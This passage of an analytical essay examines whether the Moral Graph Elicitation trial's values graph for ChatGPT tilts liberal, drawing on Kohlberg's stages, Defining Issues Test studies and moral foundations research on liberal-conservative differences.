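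That condition doesn't appear on the card. The chatbot's assurance was also hard to reconcile with the trial's purpose, since the institute wants one model for people of all ideologies and cultures. So a card that treats all faiths alike entered the graph on behalf of someone who believes only one is true. No company could give the public a chatbot that steers Muslims toward Christianity, and most Americans of either party would probably reject one. But other participants never got to vote against this person's actual view, because the interview had already removed it.

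The winning value in the religious part of the graph is "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report a direct vote between this value and "Religious Adherence", so the path between them may run through other values. They present the result as reducing ideology further than the interview already had.

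A defender of the liberal-tilt view would say that one kind of religion has replaced another. *The Art and Science of Personality Development* describes the sociologist Robert Wuthnow's distinction between seekers, who look for new meaning in spirituality, and dwellers, who find meaning in conventional religious practice. People high in openness tend to be seekers. They see religion as a personal journey and are more likely to leave the tradition they grew up in. Personal growth and personal conscience suit seekers. A dweller may think that conscience needs instruction, and the participant had a reason to agree, because by their own account their judgment at college had been selfish and the Bible corrected it.

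The winning card can also be read as an improvement on conservative terms. The participant had described maturing in their faith, and "Faith-anchored personal growth" is a fair title for that, arguably a better one than "Religious Adherence". A personal relationship with God is central to evangelical Protestantism, which is not a liberal movement. The card also keeps faith as the anchor and doesn't encourage doubt. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report what this participant thought of it.

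In the abortion scenario, Klingefjord and colleagues treat women who have had or considered an abortion as having relevant experience, and they found 60 conversations in which someone mentioned this. The most common value in them was "Informed Autonomy", which rose in the PageRank results as more votes came in. The researchers take this as a sign that the values of people with relevant experience rise to the top. But only about 13 of the 60 conversations (22%) produced "Informed Autonomy", and the rest produced 19 other values. The participant with the pregnancy scare would probably also count as experienced, and they had learned to distrust the choice they would have made on their own.

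### From mentors to critical thinking

The institute's sequence from bulleted lists to mentors to critical thinking ends with users judging for themselves, much as a liberal arts education is supposed to. *Understanding Libertarian Morality* describes the American culture war as a dispute about where moral truth is found. Conservatives find it in traditional institutions, which they see as embodying the wisdom of the ages, while liberals see it as a work in progress that people should keep reinterpreting for the benefit of all. A liberal would naturally put one's own critique last in the sequence.

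A conservative could argue that someone who goes from thinking critically to seeking out mentors has become wiser, and that the published sequence therefore has the order wrong. On this view, a clever seventeen-year-old can already find fault with any argument, but the humility to see that a grandmother or a pastor understands something the argument leaves out usually comes later. Deferring to such people takes judgment, since one has to recognise who deserves it, and it gives a person access to more experience than they could gather in one lifetime.

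The same dispute applies to Moral Graph Elicitation as a whole. Its designers look for wisdom in the changes people make to their values, which fits the idea that moral truth is still being worked out. A traditional value can win only if voters see adopting it, or returning to it, as an advance. Bush's life story shows that conservatives do see it that way, so the method doesn't rule out traditional values. But someone has to propose such a change, and in the trial GPT-4 made the proposals.

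This upgrade may not be a rejection of mentors, however. The middle step combined finding mentors with exploring options, so people who ranked critical thinking above it weren't choosing between thinking and listening to their elders. A person can keep a mentor while thinking critically about the mentor's advice. Conservatives also value critical thinking, especially about fashionable liberal ideas.

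### What three examples can support

All three upgrades arguably keep the purpose of the older value. The curious person still achieves things, the growing believer still has faith, and the critical thinker can still take advice. If conservative voters saw the changes this way, they replaced one means to an end they cared about with a better one, without conceding anything to liberals.

The argument fails for people who value discipline or obedience for its own sake. Bush didn't stay sober as a means to achievement, so he couldn't have swapped sobriety for a more enjoyable one. The participant in the abortion interview didn't obey God in order to grow as a person. How much the three upgrades disadvantage conservatives depends on how many of them think like this, which the cards don't record.

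Three examples are also very few for a graph with 100 edges, and the researchers published these because they illustrated agreement or a reduction in ideology. Even if the three had been drawn at random, and every edge were equally likely to lean left or right, all three would lean left one time in eight.

Another upgrade from the abortion scenario is not obviously liberal or conservative. Participants agreed that when someone is confused about a choice, it is wiser to help them engage with the confusion than to help them follow their intuition. A determined reader could call this liberal, because McAdams describes Bush as a man who rarely questioned his gut instincts, or conservative, because advice to follow one's heart is at least as common on the left. If this upgrade can be made to fit either side so easily, the three readings above deserve some suspicion too.

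## The view that the direction is real moral development

A crowd that rates liberal-sounding changes in values as gains in wisdom may be right. Someone who used to obey a rule because it was the rule, and now asks whether it is just, may have become wiser. If liberals hold the wiser values more strongly, a method for identifying wisdom will favor liberal values, and adjusting it to remove that difference would make its results worse.

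Psychologists have debated this view for decades. Lawrence Kohlberg, the American who founded the modern psychology of morality, held that moral reasoning develops through stages in a fixed order and that later stages are better. Liberals tend to score higher than conservatives on a questionnaire that grew out of his theory, and critics contend that it measures politics. This research did not involve crowds comparing values, but it bears on whether moving from deference toward principle is moral development or a change in political allegiance.

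### From following rules to judging them

Kohlberg divided moral development into three levels. At the first, people think about punishment and reward. At the second, the conventional level, they think about what their community expects, at first the approval of the people around them and later law and authority. At the third, the postconventional level, they judge the community's rules by principles, especially principles of justice.

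In Kohlberg's best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Fear of prison is a first-level reason, and concern for upholding the community's laws is a conventional one. Someone reasoning at the postconventional level would ask what the law against theft is for, and whether enforcing it here would be fair to everyone, including the wife and the pharmacist. The level depends on the reasons a person gives, so two people at the same level can disagree about whether Heinz should steal.

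As Haidt and Graham summarize the theory, children practise taking other people's positions and gradually notice which customs are unfair to somebody. Someone who reasons from principles still sees why a society needs rules, but can also tell when a rule is unjust, which someone who relies on the rules alone can't do. Martin Luther King, for example, saw that a law may apply to everyone and still favour some people over others. One reason to call the change growth is that the later stage keeps what was right in the earlier one and adds to it, much as a wiser value is supposed to do in the moral graph.

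In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) kept Kohlberg's belief that higher forms of moral reasoning are better but dropped his claim that people move through stages one at a time. They expect people to use several kinds of reasoning at once and to rely more and more on the advanced ones. Kohlberg modelled his highest stage on the liberal philosophy of John Rawls, whereas Rest and colleagues define postconventional reasoning as appealing to ideals for organising society that other people could share and that anyone may question.

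Rest and colleagues argue that nearly all modern philosophers meet that standard, including the libertarian Robert Nozick. In *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies* (1999), Narvaez, Getz and colleagues give Michael Sandel and Michael Walzer as right-wing examples, though Walzer spent decades editing the left-wing magazine *Dissent*. But the definition excludes people who base morality on God's will and put that will beyond question, so someone who defers to scripture without argument can't reach the top of the scale. Religious ideas can still count as postconventional if believers allow others to examine them.

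### Which of the upgrades the theory supports

Of the three upgrades that seem to lean liberal, the move from finding mentors to thinking critically fits Kohlberg's theory best. A person who only repeats a mentor's opinion has no way to decide when two mentors disagree. But Rest and colleagues require a constructive ideal as well as criticism, so a teenager who rejects everything his parents believe without replacing it hasn't reached the postconventional level.

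In the story behind "Religious Adherence", the participant had gone from thinking mainly of themselves to consulting the Bible and considering others. Rest and colleagues would probably count this as an advance from personal interests to shared norms. They would be more critical of "Faith-anchored personal growth", the winning card, because part of it concerns the importance of a person's own conscience. They don't consider "My conscience told me it was right" a sufficient justification, since nobody else can check it.

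Kohlberg's theory barely applies to discipline and curiosity. Rest and colleagues distinguish the morality of laws and institutions, which governs how strangers cooperate, from the morality of dealings with family and friends. They claim that Kohlberg's ideas are useful mainly for laws and institutions. A father's decision about homework is a family matter, where they describe unswerving loyalty and dedication as praiseworthy. So even if Kohlberg was entirely right, the trial's best-known upgrade would need another defence.

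### What the Defining Issues Test measures

Kohlberg interviewed people, classified their explanations, and found that postconventional reasoning was rare in every country, which suggests that a crowd would be a poor judge of it. Rest and colleagues reply that recognising a good consideration is easier than producing one, just as picking an old telephone number from a list is easier than recalling it. Voters in the 2023 trial also had the easier task because they judged finished stories. A crowd might therefore recognise an advance that few of its members could have explained, but it might also mistake polished reasoning for good reasoning.

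The Defining Issues Test relies on recognition. It presents six dilemmas, including Heinz's, each with 12 considerations phrased as questions. One conventional consideration is whether it isn't a citizen's duty to report an escaped criminal, whatever the circumstances. The test-taker rates the importance of every consideration and then ranks the top four. The usual result, called the P score, is the percentage of the test-taker's preferred reasoning that is postconventional.

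Rest and colleagues have a good deal of evidence that people's scores rise as they mature:

- Education accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in scores in large samples that run from junior high school pupils to people with doctorates.
- Across a dozen studies of 755 college students, scores rose between the first year and the last by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which is a large gain.
- A ten-year study found gains among people who hadn't gone to college as well as those who had.
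- People with higher scores understand moral arguments better, with correlations in the .60s.
- Of 47 comparisons with helpful behaviour or good professional decisions, 32 were statistically significant.

The gains outside college make it harder to argue that students simply pick up their professors' opinions. The link with behaviour also supports the test, although 15 of the 47 comparisons showed no reliable link. But a rising score does not prove that the later reasoning is better, and people's politics can also change as they get older. Eisenberg, in *The relation of political attitude to constraint-oriented and prosocial moral reasoning*, studied 76 pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 from a Presbyterian church and a Jewish camp, and found that the older ones were both more liberal and more advanced in their moral reasoning. Because both differed with age, higher scores among older people can't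 by themselves show whether the test measures moral development or political attitudes.

### The link with liberal politics

The correlation between scores on the test and liberal political attitudes is undisputed. Narvaez and colleagues cite a review by Rest and his co-workers of 37 statistically significant associations between the two, most of them correlations between .40 and .60. A correlation of .50 means that either measure accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other. This is substantial for psychology, but it is compatible with many conservatives scoring high and many liberals scoring low.

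Rest and colleagues think moral development itself produces the link between later moral reasoning and liberal positions. People who have just grasped why a society needs norms tend to support authorities without question. Later they expect authorities to justify themselves, and they support only established practices that serve the community's ideals. Conservative positions usually favour authority and established practice, so people who reason in the later way find liberal positions more appealing.

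*Moral judgment, personality, and attitude to authority* provides some evidence against this account. It reports that adolescents' scores were unrelated to their feelings about their mothers, their fathers, the police or the government, although higher scorers were less conservative. If growing up changes people's stance toward authority in general, their feelings about the police should show some sign of it. Rest and colleagues could answer that people can like the police and still expect them to account for themselves.

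Rest and colleagues also treat the prediction of political attitudes as one of seven signs that the test is valid, and they later adopted a new scoring index because it performed better on the seven. The new index's correlation with political attitudes is therefore partly a result of how it was chosen. The P score is older, so that choice can't explain the original association.

The main challenge came from Emler, Renwick and Malone in 1983. They had students take the test as themselves and then again as they thought a conservative or a radical would. Right-wing and moderate students scored higher when they answered as a radical. If low scorers had yet to develop postconventional reasoning, they shouldn't have been able to do this, just as someone who can't do algebra couldn't pass an algebra exam by pretending to be a mathematician. The students seem to have already understood the postconventional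 considerations but found them less convincing. Narvaez and colleagues quote the 1983 paper's conclusion that moral reasoning and political attitudes are "by and large one and the same thing".

Other researchers' results also favoured the political interpretation. In *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, 75 politically active students and graduates in a different political culture took a test of moral reasoning from their own perspective and from an opposing one. Accounting researchers, who use the test to study professional ethics, asked undergraduates to answer as extreme liberals or extreme conservatives and found that political ideology could influence scores without any change in maturity. *Morality vs. ideology* (2002) reports another experiment with the same implication for accounting research.

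The algebra comparison may be too generous to the critics, though. The test asks people to choose considerations, not explain them, so a conservative student may know which phrases a radical would pick without understanding the reasoning behind them. If so, the experiments reveal a weakness in the questionnaire but don't show that postconventional reasoning is only politics.

Younger people seem less able to raise their scores. In *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test*, Hau asked Chinese junior high school students to answer as someone with high principles of justice would, and they couldn't. Perhaps they didn't yet understand the postconventional considerations, or perhaps they didn't know what high principles were supposed to sound like. Most university students have met a radical and may have learned this from them.

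The two results fit together if the test measures understanding among young teenagers and preference among educated adults. If so, a difference in scores between two educated adults would more likely reflect their politics than their ability to understand. Differences between adults are the ones that would matter in a vote, since the trial's participants were adults. This reading is speculative, and students' gains during college don't fit it perfectly unless they come from changes in the students' politics.

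Emler, Palmer-Canton and St James (1998) ran four more studies and suggested that people on the left and right might choose whichever form of moral reasoning best expresses their political identity. Thoma (1999), in *What does the DIT measure?*, replied that moral judgment and political reasoning overlap, but that political identity can't explain the test's scores or the findings based on them.

The anthropologist Richard Shweder objected to Kohlberg's whole scheme in *Liberalism as Destiny* (1982). As Haidt and Graham describe Shweder's work, cultures draw on three kinds of ethics. One protects individuals and their choices, another protects communities and the roles within them, and the third protects the soul from degradation. Kohlberg's highest stages belong to the first. If Shweder is right that these are alternatives, a person who moves from an ethic of community to one of individual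 rights has changed outlook and may have lost as much as they gained.

### Two churches in Minnesota

Narvaez and colleagues set out to show that moral judgment and ideology are related but distinct. They chose two congregations in the same neighbourhood of the Twin Cities, each with about 300 members. The United Church of Christ congregation was known as liberal and the American Baptist one as conservative. After removing incomplete and inconsistent questionnaires, they had 96 participants.

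Members of the liberal church had an average P score of 42, compared with 32 for the Baptists. Education can't explain this gap, because the Baptists were slightly better educated.

The researchers then tried to predict people's opinions on civil liberties, including abortion, free speech and the rights of the accused. The church someone attended accounted for 27% of the variation. The P score, fundamentalist belief and political identity together accounted for 62%, and each of the three measures improved the prediction beyond the other two. The same formula accounted for 59% of the variation among 62 university students.

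This is good evidence against the strongest version of Emler's claim. If the test measured only whether people are liberal, it should have added nothing once the researchers had asked them directly. But they asked with a single question, on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative. Two people who both choose 4 can have quite different politics, and the test may have picked up differences that the question missed. Narvaez and colleagues considered but rejected a longer measure of political views because it would have been too similar to the opinions they wanted to predict.

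The P score had nearly twice the weight of political identity in the church sample, but the reverse was true among the students.

The study by Narvaez and colleagues can't show that high scorers are more mature, because the researchers assume that postconventional reasoning is an advance and rely on earlier research to support this. The opinions they predicted don't test the assumption either, because the questionnaire's designer had kept the 30 controversial items that best separated a civil liberties organisation from a group that was more selective about rights. The study shows that moral reasoning and political identity both help to explain why people hold civil libertarian opinions, but not whether those opinions are wise.

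Narvaez and colleagues do not regard conservatives as liberals whose development has stalled. They found that fundamentalist belief was most common among people with mid-range P scores, and they suggest that people who have recently come to see the need for social norms are drawn to a religion with clear ones. They add that many people are conservative for reasons unrelated to fundamentalism or conventional reasoning.

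### Whether the binding foundations are moral

Another defence of the liberal direction questions whether loyalty, authority and purity belong in morality at all. Haidt and Graham describe an influential theory, from John Jost and other psychologists, that conservatism is partly a way of reducing fear and uncertainty and of justifying inequality. If such motives also lie behind these three values, people who give them less weight may have outgrown a prejudice without losing a moral sense.

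In 2014, political psychologists in this tradition tested the idea by measuring authoritarianism and social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to stand above others. Conservatives' greater authoritarianism statistically accounted for their higher scores on the binding foundations, and liberals' weaker preference for dominance accounted for their higher scores on care and fairness. People who cared more about the binding foundations were also more hostile to other groups and more willing to support discrimination. The researchers questioned whether psychologists should treat preferences with these roots as moral.

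*Mapping the connections between politics and morality* (2013) similarly finds that the binding foundations are associated with authoritarianism and a belief that the world is dangerous, while care and fairness are associated with views about equality.

Questionnaires on right-wing authoritarianism include questions about obedience and respect for tradition, as do measures of the authority foundation. A strong relationship between the two may therefore partly mean that researchers have measured the same attitude twice. These statistics also can't establish whether authoritarianism leads people to value loyalty or valuing loyalty leads them to give authoritarian answers.

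The association with hostility is more troubling, because most conservatives would agree that hatred of outsiders is a fault. But it needn't hold for everyone. In *The Moral Ties That Bind . . . Even to Out-Groups*, Smith, Aquino and colleagues (2014) argue that the effect of the binding foundations depends on moral identity, or how central being moral is to a person's sense of self, and that these foundations can coexist with moral ties to outsiders. Care and fairness can go wrong too, as when sympathy for a victim turns into cruelty toward whoever is blamed.

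Haidt and Graham had already replied from moral foundations theory in 2007. They accept that fear and self-interest influence conservatives' views, as other motives influence liberals', but argue that many of conservatives' motives are moral. Most human societies have elaborate rules about loyalty, respect for elders and self-restraint, so a theory that treats these as immature has to explain why maturity is so rare. They also point out that the leading theories of moral psychology were developed in the 1960s and 1970s, largely in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Berkeley, two of the most liberal communities in the country.

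That history is a reason for suspicion, but a theory can be true even if everyone who worked on it shared the same politics. Nor does the fact that binding moralities are common show that they are right, since most societies also accepted slavery for much of history.

Haidt and Graham's better argument comes from the conservative writer Irving Kristol, who held that old institutions contain collective wisdom that perhaps nobody can put into words. If Kristol was right, people who keep only the practices they can justify will throw away some good ones. Growing wiser would then include learning to trust some practices one can't explain, and the move from deference to principle could be a mistake.

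Kristol's argument, however, is open to debate and appeals to the benefits of working institutions, which everyone can share. By Rest and colleagues' definition, a person who defers to tradition for this reason is reasoning postconventionally. Someone can therefore move from unthinking obedience to principled reasoning and end up conservative. If the trial's participants were rewarding better reasons, the graph should contain upgrades toward well-considered deference as well as upgrades away from it.

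### Whether a tilt would be a mistake

People can have moral motives and still reach wrong conclusions. Haidt and Graham urge liberals to take conservative objections to gay marriage seriously as moral concerns, but they think the objectors are wrong, and in the same passage they predict that gay marriage will strengthen marriage as an institution.

A partisan tilt in the moral graph could reflect either real moral development or political bias. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to agree with climate scientists that human activity is warming the planet, and that doesn't make the science biased toward Democrats. But a test that measured maturity by whether people wanted higher taxes would also correlate with party, and it would be a bad test. One can't tell whether a standard is sound just from the fact that liberals do better by it.

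Even a tilt that is harmless as moral guidance could be a problem for Moral Graph Elicitation. The case for using the graph to guide a model that everyone uses depends on people of both parties having judged the upgrades to be wise. If mainly Democrats had judged them wise, presenting the result as common ground would be misleading, even if the Democrats were right. The method's designers would then have to defend the values on their merits.

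Evidence that doesn't assume either side's idea of maturity could help decide whether the direction is growth. One test is whether people who score high on postconventional reasoning apply their principles to their opponents. The civil liberties questionnaire in the Minnesota study includes an item on banning books by people involved in "un-American activities", a ban that liberals have partisan reasons to oppose. Researchers could also ask about a university that cancels a conservative speaker, or an employer that punishes a worker for opposing abortion. If high scorers defend those people too, they are probably reasoning from principle; otherwise, Emler's interpretation looks better.

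Researchers could also follow the same adults for years, measuring both their reasoning and their politics, to see which changes first. Political identity would explain the test scores well if they rose only after people had moved left, but poorly if reasoning usually changed first or if many people's scores rose while their politics stayed the same.

People who have lived by both kinds of value are better placed than most to compare them. But those who leave a strict church and those who join one both often describe the change as growth, so their first impressions are weak evidence. It would be more informative to ask them again after ten years and check whether they can still explain their old outlook in terms its holders would accept. If those who had moved toward principle could do this and those who had moved toward deference couldn't, that would support Kohlberg's idea that the later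 stage includes the earlier one.

The Defining Issues Test doesn't cover discipline or curiosity, so judging them requires more ordinary evidence. Researchers could follow children whose parents relied mainly on one or the other, and record which children finished school, kept their promises as adults, and still liked to read. Parents in both parties would presumably care about these outcomes.

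## How far liberals and conservatives differ over loyalty, authority and purity

The suspicion that the moral graph leans liberal rests on the claim that ordinary liberals give loyalty, authority and purity less weight than conservatives do. If the difference is slight, a crowd would pass little bias on to the graph, and it isn't surprising that Republicans and Democrats agreed so often in the 2023 trial. Their agreement needs explaining only if the difference is large.

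Graham and colleagues also predicted that conservatives would rate the five foundations more evenly than liberals do. This difference matters when people compare values in pairs. Someone who rates care far above authority will usually pick care, but someone who rates them equally could pick either.

### Ratings, statements, bribes and sermons

In their first study, Graham and colleagues asked 1,613 adults on a research website how relevant 15 considerations were to deciding whether something was right or wrong. Conservatives rated loyalty, authority and purity as more relevant than liberals did, and care and fairness as less relevant. The average effect of political identity was .25, so people one standard deviation more conservative scored, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on the first three values and lower on the other two. Age, gender, income and education had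 average effects below .10. The pattern was much the same in the United States, the United Kingdom and a mixed group of other countries.

Liberals and conservatives both considered care and fairness very relevant, though, and liberals didn't generally dismiss loyalty, authority and purity. The differences were largest between people at the two ends of the political scale.

People may not know what influences their judgments, so in the second study 2,212 Americans also responded to specific statements, such as that, as a soldier, they would obey an officer's orders even if they disagreed with them. The effects of being conservative were much larger here, at .67 for loyalty, .62 for authority and .57 for purity, compared with −.32 for care and −.43 for fairness. These figures come from a statistical model that corrects for unreliable questions, and the loyalty questions were very unreliable.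 One was whether the government should put its own people's well-being ahead of other nations', which is close to a policy question.

In the third study, 8,193 people on another website, YourMorals.org, said how much money they would need to do something taboo in secret, with nothing bad happening to them afterwards. The acts included kicking a dog in the head, renouncing their citizenship and getting a blood transfusion from a child molester. Answers ranged from doing it for free to a million dollars, or never for any amount. Conservatives wanted considerably more money than liberals to violate the binding foundations. After the researchers allowed for churchgoing, age, gender and education, the effect of being conservative was .42 for loyalty and .31 for authority, but only .11 for purity.

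On care and fairness, conservatives were very slightly more reluctant than liberals, with effects of .06 and .07. Graham and colleagues suspect that conservatives dislike trading any moral rule for money, which would raise all their scores. A simpler explanation is that conservatives mind cruelty and cheating as much as liberals do when they imagine doing these things themselves. Either way, the study is better evidence of a difference over the binding foundations than over care and fairness.

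Libertarians complicate any comparison between the parties. The 1,034 libertarians in the study were the most willing to break every kind of taboo for money, and their moral profile was closer to that of liberals than to that of conservatives. Some libertarians vote Republican for economic reasons, so a sample of Republicans will include people who care little about authority or purity.

The last study compared 69 sermons from Unitarian churches, which are very liberal, with 34 from Southern Baptist churches. The researchers counted words connected with each foundation. Baptist preachers used more words about authority (by 0.81 standard deviations) and purity (0.99), while Unitarians used more about care (0.56) and fairness (0.65). Contrary to the prediction, Unitarians also used many more loyalty words.

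Raters who didn't know which church a passage came from then read 3,281 uses of the 23 words that differed most. Unitarians often used such words to reject loyalty to the group or to praise independence. In context, Baptists supported loyalty 0.41 standard deviations more than Unitarians did, and authority 1.08 standard deviations more.

Before turning to sermons, Graham and colleagues tried speeches from the Republican and Democratic conventions. The speeches contained so many policy proposals and appeals to the political center that the researchers couldn't isolate what was morally distinctive by counting words. Preachers address people who already share their outlook. The trial's participants chose values for a chatbot that everyone would use, so their situation was more like a candidate's than a preacher's.

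### The size of the gap on each foundation

Liberals outnumbered conservatives by more than two to one in each of the three questionnaire studies, and all the participants had sought out the websites. A nationally representative survey of 1,001 Americans, which *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives* (Graham, Nosek and Haidt, 2012) used for comparison, is a better guide to the country. On a scale from 0 to 5, the gap between liberals and conservatives in rated relevance ranged from 0.25 for loyalty to 0.63 for purity, or about a fifth to a half of a standard deviation.

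On average, liberals rated the individualizing foundations well above the binding ones (3.67 versus 2.80), whereas conservatives rated the two sets almost equally (3.33 versus 3.21).

More recent estimates come from meta-analyses. Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, combined 89 samples containing 33,804 people with another 192,870 from YourMorals.org. They confirmed the basic differences but found that the YourMorals results were inflated, partly because the site attracts people interested in politics. Castilla-Estévez (2026), in *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, pooled 46 studies from 89 countries, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and found correlations of similar size.

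The table gives the average ratings from the national survey, the average agreement with statements in the second website study, and, for countries outside the United States, the pooled correlations with being conservative or right-wing.

| Foundation | Relevance, national survey: liberals | Relevance, national survey: conservatives | Agreement, website: liberals | Agreement, website: conservatives | Correlation outside the US |
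|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.77 | 3.43 | 3.53 | 2.98 | −.15 |
| Fairness | 3.57 | 3.22 | 3.76 | 3.05 | −.24 |
| Loyalty | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.85 | 2.32 | .28 |
| Authority | 2.95 | 3.30 | 2.39 | 3.58 | .39 |
| Purity | 2.53 | 3.16 | 1.63 | 3.04 | .36 |

Political identity accounts for about 15% of the variation in how much people value authority (a correlation of .39). If both were normally distributed, about 63% of the more conservative half of a population would be in the upper half on authority, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. For care, only about 55% of the more liberal half would be in the upper half. The gaps may be somewhat wider in the United States, because Kivikangas and colleagues found larger differences there and in New Zealand than in the European countries they examined.

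The size of the gap also depends on the questionnaire. Castilla-Estévez found that the standard 30-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire produced stronger correlations than other measures for every foundation except care. For purity, the correlation was stronger by roughly .20, a large difference given the pooled correlation of .36. A good part of the reported gap may therefore come from psychologists' usual choice of questionnaire.

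In 2023, psychologists published a revised questionnaire based on data from 25 populations. Wide use of the original had exposed gaps in the theory, according to PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024). The revised version divides fairness into equality (treating people the same) and proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute). According to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, people on the left prioritize care and especially equality, while conservatives consider all six foundations important and rate loyalty, authority and purity substantially higher than the left does. Both sides value proportionality, so much of the apparent gap on fairness is a disagreement about equality.

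Other measures of morality give partly similar results. In *Morality as cooperation, politics as conflict*, van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues used a rival theory that treats morality as a collection of rules for cooperation. Across samples from the United States, Denmark and the Netherlands and an international online group, they found that conservatism was consistently related to deference. In a representative Finnish sample, self-described conservatives valued the binding foundations more than liberals did, but the two groups barely differed on care and fairness. The difference over authority seems to be the most consistent.

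The average for conservatives may combine two different groups. *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives* (Dolan, 2025) describes research from Portugal in which the psychologists Pedro Costa and Paulo Moreira surveyed 425 adults. About 38% scored high on care and fairness and low on loyalty, authority and purity, and this group was the most likely to be liberal. Two other groups were on the right. About 26% of the sample scored high on all five foundations and tended to be religious and resistant to change. Another 20% scored low on all five and were conservative mainly about economics.

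Costa and Moreira also subtracted each person's average score from their score on each foundation, to show which foundations people put first. By this measure, conservatives prioritized the binding foundations rather than weighing all five evenly. A drawback of the method is that anyone who scores relatively low on care must score relatively high on something else. The sample was also not random, as people recruited their acquaintances. Still, if American Republicans are similarly divided, considerably fewer of them might object to a move away from obedience than the average suggests.

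### Whether everyone is really judging harm

The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that all moral judgment is about harm. On their account, a conservative who condemns disrespect toward a teacher believes it hurts somebody, perhaps the pupil who never learns to listen. Liberals and conservatives would then have the same kind of moral mind and disagree only about what causes harm. In studies published in 2015, Schein and Gray reported that harm is the moral concern that comes most readily to mind for both sides, and that people judge other offences by how closely they resemble harm.

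Schein and Gray also doubt that the questionnaire always measures morality. A liberal might agree that children should respect their teachers only because classrooms work better that way. Jung and Clifford (2024), in *Varieties of Values*, tested this with a representative panel of 863 Americans. They showed each person six value statements from a list of 102 and asked whether the person agreed. They then asked how much that answer was connected to the person's fundamental beliefs about right and wrong, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much).

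Among people who endorsed each foundation, the average rating was 4.25 for care, 4.18 for fairness, 3.90 for purity, 3.78 for loyalty and 3.53 for authority. People seem to regard harm as more central to morality, as Schein and Gray would expect. But 3.53 is above the middle of the scale, so most people who value authority don't see it as merely practical. The survey can't show whether they value it because they think disrespect causes harm.

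The two theories make less difference to the moral graph than they might seem to. A mother will want her son to obey whether she believes that disobedience will ruin him or that it is simply wrong, but her reason affects what could change her mind. If Schein and Gray are right, a mother who believes that disobedience will ruin her son should be open to evidence that strict discipline also does damage. The trial's story about discipline offered such evidence, since its narrator ended up exhausted. Conservatives who accepted that upgrade may have been responding to a harm that both sides recognise.

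### Judging famous people and particular wrongs

In Moral Graph Elicitation, participants judge whether a person in a story has become wiser, which is a rather different task from agreeing with a statement about authority. In a 2013 experiment that came closer to judging a person, 100 experts assessed how far 40 influential figures had promoted or undermined each foundation, and then 177 liberal and conservative American professors rated the moral character of the same figures.

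Liberal and conservative professors both thought better of people who had promoted care, fairness and purity. Promoting loyalty or authority didn't improve anyone's reputation with either group. This seems to support the view that liberals and conservatives converge, since both apparently admired people for much the same reasons.

Liberal professors, however, thought worse of people who had promoted authority, and they differed most clearly from conservative professors on this foundation. The experiment therefore still shows an asymmetry, but a smaller one. It is also a limited test of the public's views, because professors are unusual, and conservative ones perhaps especially so. Famous leaders can promote loyalty and authority for terrible purposes, so the professors may have been judging those purposes.

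Political scientists had people in Britain and the United States judge short descriptions of moral violations and compared how the left and right ranked them. Even people at opposite political extremes ranked the violations in much the same order. The two sides differed on care, authority and loyalty in the direction that moral foundations theory predicts, but these differences explained very little of why people thought some acts were worse than others. The rankings agreed much less when the researchers used items from the standard questionnaire instead.

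Liberals and conservatives disagree more when they describe their own morality in general terms than when they consider what somebody did, which is probably the best evidence against a strong partisan tilt. The trial's voters read about a particular person, which should have brought Republicans and Democrats closer together. But people agree more easily on what counts as a violation than on what counts as an improvement. Nearly everyone thinks an employee who sabotages her boss has behaved badly, but they can still disagree about whether an employee who defers to her boss would be wiser if she stopped.

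### Whose authority people have in mind

Conservatives may score higher on authority because the word makes people think of police officers and military commanders, whom conservatives tend to like. Questions about loyalty often mention the country. If they mentioned a labor union instead, liberals might well appear more loyal. Voelkel and Brandt (2019), in *The effect of ideological identification on the endorsement of moral values*, tested how much of the difference between liberals and conservatives comes from such associations.

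In the first experiment, 542 Americans answered one of four versions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. One was the original, and in each of the other three, every item referred to a single group (liberals, conservatives or middle-class people). For instance, an item about the importance of justice might ask about justice for liberals. The table shows how much scores changed with each step toward the conservative end of a seven-point scale.

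| Foundation | Original | Middle-class people | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | .22 | .12 | .26 | −.10 |
| Authority | .27 | .16 | .32 | −.06 |
| Purity | .34 | .26 | .30 | .05 |

When the items were about liberals, conservatives scored lower than liberals on loyalty, and the differences on authority and purity were too small to distinguish from chance. When the items were about middle-class people, conservatives still scored higher on all three binding foundations. An effect of .16 amounts to a gap of nearly one point on a six-point scale between the most liberal and the most conservative participants, compared with about 1.6 points on the original questionnaire.

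Some of the altered items were awkward, so Voelkel and Brandt ran a second experiment with short scenes. In one, a student calls her professor a fool in class, and the professor is liberal, conservative or of no stated politics. The 416 participants rated how wrong the behaviour was. When the scenes gave no politics, conservatives judged violations of loyalty, authority and purity more harshly than liberals did. When the targets were liberal, only the purity difference remained. In the scenes without stated politics, the two groups did not reliably differ on care, and conservatives were slightly harsher about unfairness.

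Voelkel and Brandt conclude that liberals and conservatives differ partly because people favour their own side, and partly because conservatives give the binding foundations (loyalty, authority and purity) more weight even when neither side is involved. In their first experiment, using a neutral target reduced the gap on authority by around 40%.

Most values cards published from the trial don't name a political group, so the neutral versions are the nearest comparison. But people can still imagine a group. The card on religious adherence doesn't mention a particular church, but a liberal voter may well picture a conservative one, and might feel differently about a Black Baptist congregation that organises voter registration. In such cases, a lean in the votes would reflect people's opinions of each other as much as their values.

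### Whether politics comes first

The political scientists Peter Hatemi, Charles Crabtree and Kevin Smith argued in 2019 that political beliefs shape people's moral intuitions more than the reverse, although moral foundations theory is often taken to mean that intuitions make people liberal or conservative. In surveys that questioned the same people more than once, they found that political beliefs predicted people's later moral foundations. A person might join the Republicans because of family or taxes, for example, and then learn to speak of authority as other Republicans do.

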